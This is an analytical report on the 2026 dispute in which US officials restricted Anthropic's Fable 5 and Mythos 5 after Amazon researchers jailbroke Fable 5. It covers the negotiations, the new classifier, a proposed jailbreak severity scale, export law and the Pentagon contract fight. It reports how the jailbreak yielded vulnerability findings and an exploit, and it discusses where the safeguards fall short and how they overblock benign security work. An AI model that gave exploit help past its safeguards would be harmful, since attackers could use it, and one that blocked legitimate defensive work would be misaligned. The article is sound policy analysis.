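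The subject of the talks had also changed overnight. On Friday officials wanted Amodei to take a model offline, and he spent the afternoon refusing. By Saturday both models were offline, and Brown was discussing how to bring them back. He had nothing comparable to refuse and good reason to be accommodating, so almost anyone in his position would have seemed easier to deal with than Amodei. The government had also changed its lead from Bessent to Lutnick, and any improvement in tone could have come from that change.

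Amodei had not always failed with this White House. In December 2025 he met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the trip as an effort to mend strained relations. In April 2026, with the Pentagon dispute already in court, he met Wiles and Bessent. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quoted a Trump adviser as saying the matter had gone to Wiles so that she could "hear Dario out". His manner did not ruin that meeting, which suggests that it alone does not explain why other negotiations failed.

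There is still a good case that officials were glad to see less of Amodei. He had reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post that he later deleted. In March someone leaked a message in which he told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised for the tone. Brown had no such history. The change quite likely made the daily conversations less hostile, and several people who followed them said so. There is much less evidence that it got either model back sooner.

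### What else changed in those weeks

Several other things were happening at the same time, any of which might have moved the government.

| Date in June | Event | Anthropic's people involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Commerce issues the export order | Amodei |
| 13–14 | Weekend calls with Lutnick and Cairncross | Brown, Heck |
| 14 | Security experts publish an open letter | None as negotiators |
| 15 | First meetings in person in Washington | Graham, Carlini, Orr |
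| 17 | G7 lunch, after which Trump says talks are "going fine" | Amodei |
| 19 | Axios publishes Trump's interview | None |
| 24 | Gizmodo relays Wired's report that talks have improved | Brown, Heck |
| 26 | Lutnick lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5 | Brown, who receives the letter |
| 30 | The government lifts the restrictions on Fable 5 | The company announces it |

The technical repair is the most likely main cause of Fable 5's return. US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz. CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected one set of changes, and the model returned after the company strengthened its protections further. If officials had only wanted a more agreeable negotiator, they could have restored Fable 5 by June 24, when Wired was already reporting better relations.

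A repair to Fable 5 explains less about the return of Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that came back first, to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but he also limited access to organisations named in an annex, so he was relying at least partly on who would use the model. Officials and executives can negotiate such a list directly, so Brown and Heck could have made the most difference here. How the list was agreed, and who proposed which names, remains private.

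Trump's approval was probably necessary, because he had authorised the restriction. Lutnick would have struggled to relax it while the president was calling Anthropic a threat. But a week passed between the interview and the first relaxation, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted another four days. Trump's warmer tone may also have been as much a result of progress as a cause of it, if Lutnick had told him in France that the talks were going well.

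Before any of this, on Sunday, June 14, cybersecurity specialists published the open letter, addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. They argued that what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do was a "necessary capability" in any model meant to write secure code, and that officials should not treat it as an offensive one. They wrote that the controls had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. According to Kahn, they also believed that other models already offered the capability.

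The reported number of signatories rose from nearly 80 to more than 100, presumably as more people signed. They included senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe. The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks* (2026) also names Alex Stamos of Stanford, Ian Levy and Katie Moussouris. Moussouris was the outside expert Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, which made her well informed but also open to criticism. On X, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, mocked the company for choosing her, pointing to the pronouns in her profile and a hat supporting Democrats.

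The signatories mainly wanted officials to revoke the controls, arguing that the jailbreak did not matter much. Officials instead made Anthropic do more to stop it. The letter may still have helped prompt work on standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which Axios reported was underway between the company and the government by June 19. The experts had given officials a reason to want such standards, although Anthropic had made much the same argument in a statement two days before the letter.

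Allied governments pressed Lutnick directly. At the summit's opening dinner on June 15, leaders asked about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and one source said these could be countries or companies (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). Lutnick's June 26 letter also used the phrase "trusted partners", but this does not appear to have been a concession to the allies, since the institutions on its list were American and the phrase had already appeared in the June 2 executive order. European officials were still complaining about their dependence on Washington when the letter came out. They got Fable 5 back when Anthropic restored it globally on July 1, but lifting the order would have restored their access even if they had not lobbied for it.

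Customers may have pressed the government to restore access, but this is poorly documented. About 200 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The government restored access for organisations of this kind first, which could be because their complaints carried weight or because officials had worked out for themselves that defenders needed the model. Some officials had their own reasons to end the dispute. One told Politico that a prolonged ban would mean every new model needed the government's permission, and called this "an extremely bad situation".

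Kahn prefers a political explanation for the whole conflict. Other technology companies had flattered Trump, given money to his causes and hired people he liked, while Anthropic had chosen not to. On this view, having Brown and Heck negotiate was a late attempt to fix a loyalty problem. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Its president, Greg Brockman, had become the largest donor to Trump's main political fund, and the company never received an export order. Good connections may have earned OpenAI gentler treatment, but it still had to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5.

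Anthropic's earlier hires also count against a purely political explanation, because they did not prevent the order. After the Pentagon dispute, the company had hired Ballard Partners, a Republican-leaning lobbying firm, and it had recruited several Republicans, including Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a lobbying group that supports AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that Anthropic could concede only so much before it alienated its employees and customers.

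None of Brown's arrival, Trump's good opinion or the experts' letter was enough by itself to end the ban, because the restrictions were still in place after all three. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed, since they overlapped and the same officials were exposed to all of them. Isolating the negotiators' effect would require a period when they changed while the demand, the officials and the model's safeguards stayed the same, and there was no such period in June.

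### Anthropic's government staff after June

Brown kept his new role after the models were back. On September 2, Lutnick introduced him at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Brown told the audience that he "really" loved a recent Trump post praising data centres, and pointed to Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity bills. This was a noticeable change for a company that had made a point of not flattering the president.

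Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), a report on that week's events, calls Brown instrumental in repairing the relationship. Lutnick, who ran the government's side, instead credited the company's compliance. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic," and explained, "They've done what we asked." He may have been avoiding the question about Amodei, but he also passed up an obvious opportunity to credit Anthropic's choice of negotiator.

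Anthropic had meanwhile created a more senior post for government relations, chief global affairs officer. Dastin reported that on August 4 it gave the job to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former California justice. Cuéllar had also been president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute (Pho, 2026, *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world*). He is responsible for relations with the US government and with other countries where Anthropic is expanding.

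Cuéllar was not an obvious choice for pleasing Trump. He had been a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House and had helped advance SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Anthropic had supported that law, and Sacks had attacked the company for backing state regulation. Cuéllar's experience looks better suited to courts, legislatures and foreign ministries than to winning over this administration, which Brown was already doing. Anthropic has also moved its former general counsel into a role coordinating with governments abroad, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*.

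## What did Anthropic fix and promise to get its models back?

While Brown and Heck talked to officials, Anthropic's engineers worked on a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Government testers rejected the engineers' first changes, and the finished version launched with Fable 5 on July 1. By then the company had also made four commitments to the government and proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. Throughout, Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous.

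### What weaker models could do

Anthropic argued that a jailbreak is only as serious as the help it gives an attacker beyond what other tools offer. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same, and reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether at least eight models could write the exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

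The company concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The security experts who wrote to Lutnick had reached much the same view two weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2026), they conceded in their letter that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good", and they named several of the models that Anthropic later listed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 people had signed by June 16. Most of them had probably not seen Amazon's report, so the number of signatures adds little to the technical evidence. But Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat Anthropic's test, so misreporting the results would have been a considerable risk for the company.

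The test was narrower than the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. It compared models on the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to find. It did not show what the same technique would have got out of Fable 5 on harder software, where Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7 might have failed. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Officials were worried about those abilities. Anthropic answered that the technique gave access to only one borderline behaviour, but it published no results for harder software.

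### Why the first changes were not enough

CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first changes that Anthropic's engineers brought to Washington and required more work. The US official who described this to Axios said the government had run its own tests but did not explain what the testers had found.

Anthropic's account of those two weeks doesn't mention a rejected version. Anthropic says it built the new classifier "working closely with the government", and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats CAISI's opinion, with Anthropic as its only source.

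It is odd that CAISI would praise safeguards it had just found inadequate. Its researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted Anthropic to close this gap. They may also have thought the safeguards were better than any rival's but too weak for a model this capable. The official is anonymous, but their account helps explain why the talks went on for two weeks after Anthropic's engineers arrived with changes already prepared.

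### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, Fable 5 may still give some information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations that an attacker might devise.

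In a follow-up post in July, Anthropic said it wants all of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block every request for what it calls prohibited uses, such as ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems, because these help attackers far more than defenders. It also wants them to block high-risk work that security professionals do every day, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

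Low-risk work includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction. They also sometimes block benign work, such as debugging or repairing simple flaws, though Anthropic does not intend them to.

Under these categories, most of what Amazon found was low-risk. The exploit is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, because the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Fable 5 should therefore have refused to write one, even if Haiku 4.5 would have done so. Anthropic's statement that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work" does not fit the company's own rules very well.

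### The cost of a wider safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. Because the cutoff is well short of dangerous requests, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it still produces only harmless or borderline help. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was of this kind.

With a wider margin, an attacker has to get further past the cutoff before reaching anything useful, but the classifier also flags more ordinary requests. Fable 5's margin was already unusually wide, and Anthropic said the new classifier would flag still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not publish the size of the increase.

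An example with invented numbers shows how a wider margin affects harmless users. Suppose a model receives a million harmless coding requests and 100 requests from attackers each day. Its classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or 10,000, and catches 95% of the attacks, or 95. The developer then widens the margin, which raises the false-alarm rate to 3% and the share of attacks caught to 99%. The classifier now blocks four more attacks a day and 20,000 more harmless requests. A programmer who sends 50 requests a day goes from about one false alarm every two days to three.

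Whether stopping four attacks justifies 20,000 interruptions depends on what the attackers would have gained. The developer should probably accept the interruptions if one of the attackers could have shut down a bank, but interrupting ordinary users would achieve almost nothing if all four attackers could get the same help from another public model.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, who gets a weaker model's answer instead of none. This also weakens the protection, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A blocked attacker might therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards also block the request.

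Alex Stamos, who organised the experts' letter, objected to the overall approach to the fix, telling Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". This overstates the result, since Fable 5 could still do much of that work when it returned. He was right that defenders would face most of the false alarms, because their requests look most like an attacker's.

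### The return in stages

In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on both models had "yielded significant progress", but he restored access only to Mythos 5, and only for selected American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Scoop*, other agencies had decided by that weekend that Fable 5 was safe to release, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve it.

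On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day through its own apps and developer platform. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners, at home and abroad. The order no longer required a licence for this, so the company was apparently seeking the government's agreement by choice.

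### Four commitments

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also published four commitments to the government. It wrote that the list combined existing work with new proposals, and it had already worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The table lists each commitment and how far someone outside the company and the government could check it.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What outsiders can check |
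|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff helping the testers | Little, unless the testers or the company publish something. Anthropic's wording leaves open who decides which models qualify |
| Sharing information on safeguards | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, new safeguards for the government to test, and threat reports before publication | The threat reports, once published, but not whether officials saw them first |
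| Resources for joint research | Dedicated teams, a "significant" allocation of computing power, and expertise in testing | Almost nothing, because the promise contains no amounts |
| A common industry standard | Work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing | Most of it, since a standard has to be public for other companies to adopt it |

The government can check the first three promises itself, and it has good reason to, since Anthropic made them to the government. But the public might not learn if Anthropic fell short or if officials asked for more than the list contains. None of the four promises includes a deadline or a penalty.

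The fourth promise has produced the most visible activity, though not quite in the promised form. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies plan to create it "on their own, without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch it by early 2027. In June Anthropic had promised to work on a standard with its competitors and the government. A body without government oversight could still consult officials, but it would give them less control than that promise suggested.

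Alongside the four commitments, Anthropic set up a programme through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Researchers can check some of this by sending a report and timing the reply.

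### Grading a jailbreak

The White House and Anthropic were drafting a shared framework for assessing security risks by June 18, according to a Politico report that the Miami Herald cites. Anthropic outlined its own version on June 30, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners, and published a fuller draft in July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

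The draft rates a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating starts with four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
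- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

Raters score each criterion and add the scores to get an initial level. They can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the process ends there and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

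Neither side has published a CJS rating for Amazon's finding. The next table applies the criteria to what each said about it in June.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models could do the same | High, because it unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth | Narrow, covering one borderline behaviour | Wide, if those full abilities were available |
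| Ease of weaponization | High, because the technique was "relatively simple" | High |
| Discoverability | High, at least once the press had described it | High, because six companies found it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides largely agree on the last two criteria. Anthropic's executives told officials that the technique was simple, according to a source who spoke to Axios. They meant to reassure the officials, but a simple technique scores higher on the company's own scale. The dispute is therefore mostly about capability gain, which people can test by giving the same tasks to other models. If officials had used the scale on June 12, they could have asked Amodei for those test results instead of arguing about whether the bypass was a real jailbreak, though the tests would have taken longer than 90 minutes.

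The rule about zero gain favours Anthropic because it makes the company's best evidence decisive and sets aside the two criteria on which the finding looks worst. If the testers decided that the technique gave attackers even a small advantage, its simplicity would count again and could raise the rating well above CJS-0. The rating also depends on whether testers score only what the researchers obtained or what the technique might obtain on a harder target. Officials would presumably insist that testers score what it might obtain.

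Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single vulnerability, but for whole models it means that each time a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

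A developer that rates its own product also has a commercial reason to find that the gain is zero. The scale cannot remove that incentive, but it does push the developer to say which other models it used for comparison, and outsiders can then repeat the test. (How governments should handle jailbreak reports is a separate question from how to grade them.)

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners on the draft. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. A shared scale would make companies' reports easier to compare, but it would not have settled the June dispute unless officials had accepted it too.

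### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic later reduced some of the interruptions. When it released Fable 5.1, an upgraded version of the model, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* connects the change to complaints from developers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

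The classifiers may have intervened less often because they had become better at telling attackers from programmers, or because Anthropic had narrowed the safety margin. The company described the change as an improvement to its safeguards, but the percentages fit either explanation. Deciding which is right would require knowing whether the new version still caught as many attacks.

The company has also added a way of detecting misuse that does not interrupt the user. After Claude answers, the system asks it for a short assessment of whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that on Fable 5 this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A false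 alarm takes up a reviewer's time but does not disrupt the programmer's work. However, the results measure agreement with another of Anthropic's own systems, so they will not reveal a kind of attack that both miss.

Independent testers have since tried to break the repaired model. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers needed less than $300 to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were among the strongest available, but not of how much the new classifier contributed, because FAR.AI did not test the June version. A model that withstood these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.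 AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### A real risk or a political need?

Officials had good reasons to take the gap seriously. Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers had got past them within days of the launch. One result was an exploit that the safeguards should have stopped. Officials also had some reason to doubt that Anthropic would quickly find out what a more determined attacker could get the same way. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve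 Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*). Above all, CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first changes, which suggests that officials wanted more than a public concession.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes the technique as apparently giving researchers information useful for cyberattacks. But CNAS published it on June 26, before Anthropic reported that weaker models could do the same.

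The case for a political need starts with those tests. If Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, blocking it on Fable 5 protected almost no one, and sending the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 weakened that protection further. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report and once advised on an international agreement that covers export controls, called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided" in an interview with CyberScoop. As soon as the models were offline, officials also began discussing much more than the bypass. On June 15 an administration official told Axios that "the immediate crisis was averted" but that a long-term problem remained. Anthropic had meetings planned with the CIA and the White House science adviser about following the voluntary June 2 executive order. Most of the promises it eventually made concerned future models and would have been just as useful to the government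 if Amazon had found nothing.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider pattern. The administration had set out to remove oversight of AI in January 2025, but by June 2026 it was "fumbling toward" ever more drastic powers over the industry, and over Anthropic in particular. On this reading, officials lacked a working process for approving powerful models and used the jailbreak to get such a process from Anthropic, which had just released the most powerful model.

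The published evidence better supports the political explanation for most, but not all, of what Anthropic gave up. The technique seems to have offered attackers little, and the early access, research teams and computing power did nothing to stop it. But the testers rejected the first changes, which suggests that at least some officials believed the technical problem was real. They may have been right about a danger that Amazon's demonstration did not reveal. The government's tests could show whether the technique got anything out of Fable 5 that weaker models could not match, but officials have not published them.

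## What legal force do the demands have, and what happens when a developer refuses?

Anthropic obeyed the Commerce order of June 12 while protesting that the order was a mistake. Less than four months earlier, it had refused a Pentagon ultimatum and sued when the government punished it for refusing. Officials relied on different laws in the two disputes, and those laws largely determined what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing.

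### How using Claude became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about customers in China, often before publishing a broader restriction.

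Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a longer chain of reasoning than a letter about a shipment of chips. The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the legal grounds he cited. His argument seems to run as follows:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology covered by the export rules.
2. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation, section 744.22(b), lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
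3. Letting someone use a model over the internet "releases" it to that person, even though the model stays on the company's servers.
4. Under the "deemed export" rule, such a release counts as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States, like a German customer in Ohio.

Mayer Brown questions whether a model is controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Plans for a jet engine fit that definition, but Lutnick did not identify what Fable 5 was necessary for. The nearest precedent, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, covered only a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who obtains them run the model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce even that rule.

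The objection to the third step is stronger. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. Commerce's export bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions are still on its website. Members of Congress have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests they think the bureau lacks it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt. The bureau can change its position, but companies had relied on the old one for years, and Lutnick seems to have assumed he had the power.

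The order was also much wider than the danger it described. Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent".

A free-speech challenge is possible, though less certain to succeed. In the 1990s, programmers challenged the government's licence requirement for exporting encryption software, and one federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that Commerce was similarly requiring a licence for text that a model produces for foreign readers. Commerce would reply that it was restricting a tool because of what people can do with it. Courts have barely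 begun to consider whether a model's output is anyone's speech.

Kessler, the head of the export bureau, gave the government's fullest public defence of the order in July. He told the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. According to S&P Global, he defended the lack of outside review by saying that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their approval to tell a company that it must apply for one.

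That is a reasonable account of how the bureau handles these letters, but it doesn't establish that Commerce had authority over remote access. It also fits Lutnick's use of section 744.22(b) better than his use of section 4817. Section 4817 requires several agencies to identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment, and the power in its subsection (b) applies to technologies they have identified. A letter that no other agency reviewed seems to fit poorly with that requirement. Commerce would have had a better case for a narrower order that covered users in China and Russia and relied on section 744.22(b) alone.

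### Why Anthropic obeyed

A company may be wise to follow an order even if it thinks the order is probably unlawful. Under the Act, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can exceed $300,000 per violation. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running and a thousand foreign users had got through its checks, civil penalties of $300,000 each would have come to $300 million. Its executives would also have risked prison by relying on their lawyers' reading of a statute that no court had applied to AI models.

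Suing while obeying would have avoided those penalties, but Anthropic would have been unlikely to win. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Anthropic would therefore have had to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers altogether or had violated the Constitution. A lawsuit also wouldn't have been much faster than talking. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after suing, which its lawyers would have considered very quick. Commerce lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them.

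Anthropic also needed the goodwill of the officials it would have been suing. Lutnick could restore access with a single letter, or replace a defective order with a better-drafted one if a judge struck it down. Complying was also consistent with Anthropic's stated view that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its complaint was about the procedure and the evidence.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The company, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, partly because it said Commerce had exceeded its authority. A customer may be better placed than a developer to bring such a case, because it does not need Commerce to approve its next product. But Commerce lifted the controls the day Mayer Brown reported the lawsuit, leaving little for a judge to block. Kessler clearly expects to be able to use the power again.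 He told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June 2 executive order.

### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon dispute began as a contract negotiation. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, keeping only its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

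In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered staff to put similar wording, "any lawful use", into all of the department's AI contracts. In email negotiations with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei gave up most of the remaining restrictions but not those two.

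Amodei had different reasons for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully collect many scraps of information about someone that reveal little until a model combines them. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

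Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to accept. The Pentagon publicly put the deadline at 5:01 pm, though Lin's order gives 5:00. If the company refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would also cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act.

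These threats contradicted each other. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant arguing that the military needed Claude, while the designation required Hegseth to argue that Claude was too risky to keep. Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

The Act's reach would have depended on what Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply. The two prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, or even see how the Pentagon was using the model. An order to deliver the existing Claude without those terms would have resembled the purchases Congress wrote the Act for. If Claude itself had refused the work, the government would have had to compel Anthropic to retrain it, and an order to make a new product that the company objected to would have been much harder to defend. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so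 no court had to decide.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. Shortly after five, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban covered cloud providers and chip suppliers, even for work unrelated to defence.

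### OpenAI's agreement

Late that night, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the Pentagon had accepted two principles and that the contract included both: a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. To many readers, these sounded like the terms over which Hegseth had just blacklisted Anthropic.

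The important difference was that OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected. According to the extracts it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the limits on weapons rely on existing law and military policy. OpenAI kept control of its own safeguards, provided the models only through the cloud, and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement. Within days the two sides added an explicit promise that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

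In the leaked staff message for which he later apologised, Amodei also dismissed this agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had an obvious reason to criticise a rival's deal, but the original wording did leave his main concern unanswered, because it offered little protection against surveillance that was already legal. OpenAI's best reply is that a filter it controls may protect people better than prohibitions like Anthropic's, because the supplier cannot check whether those are followed.

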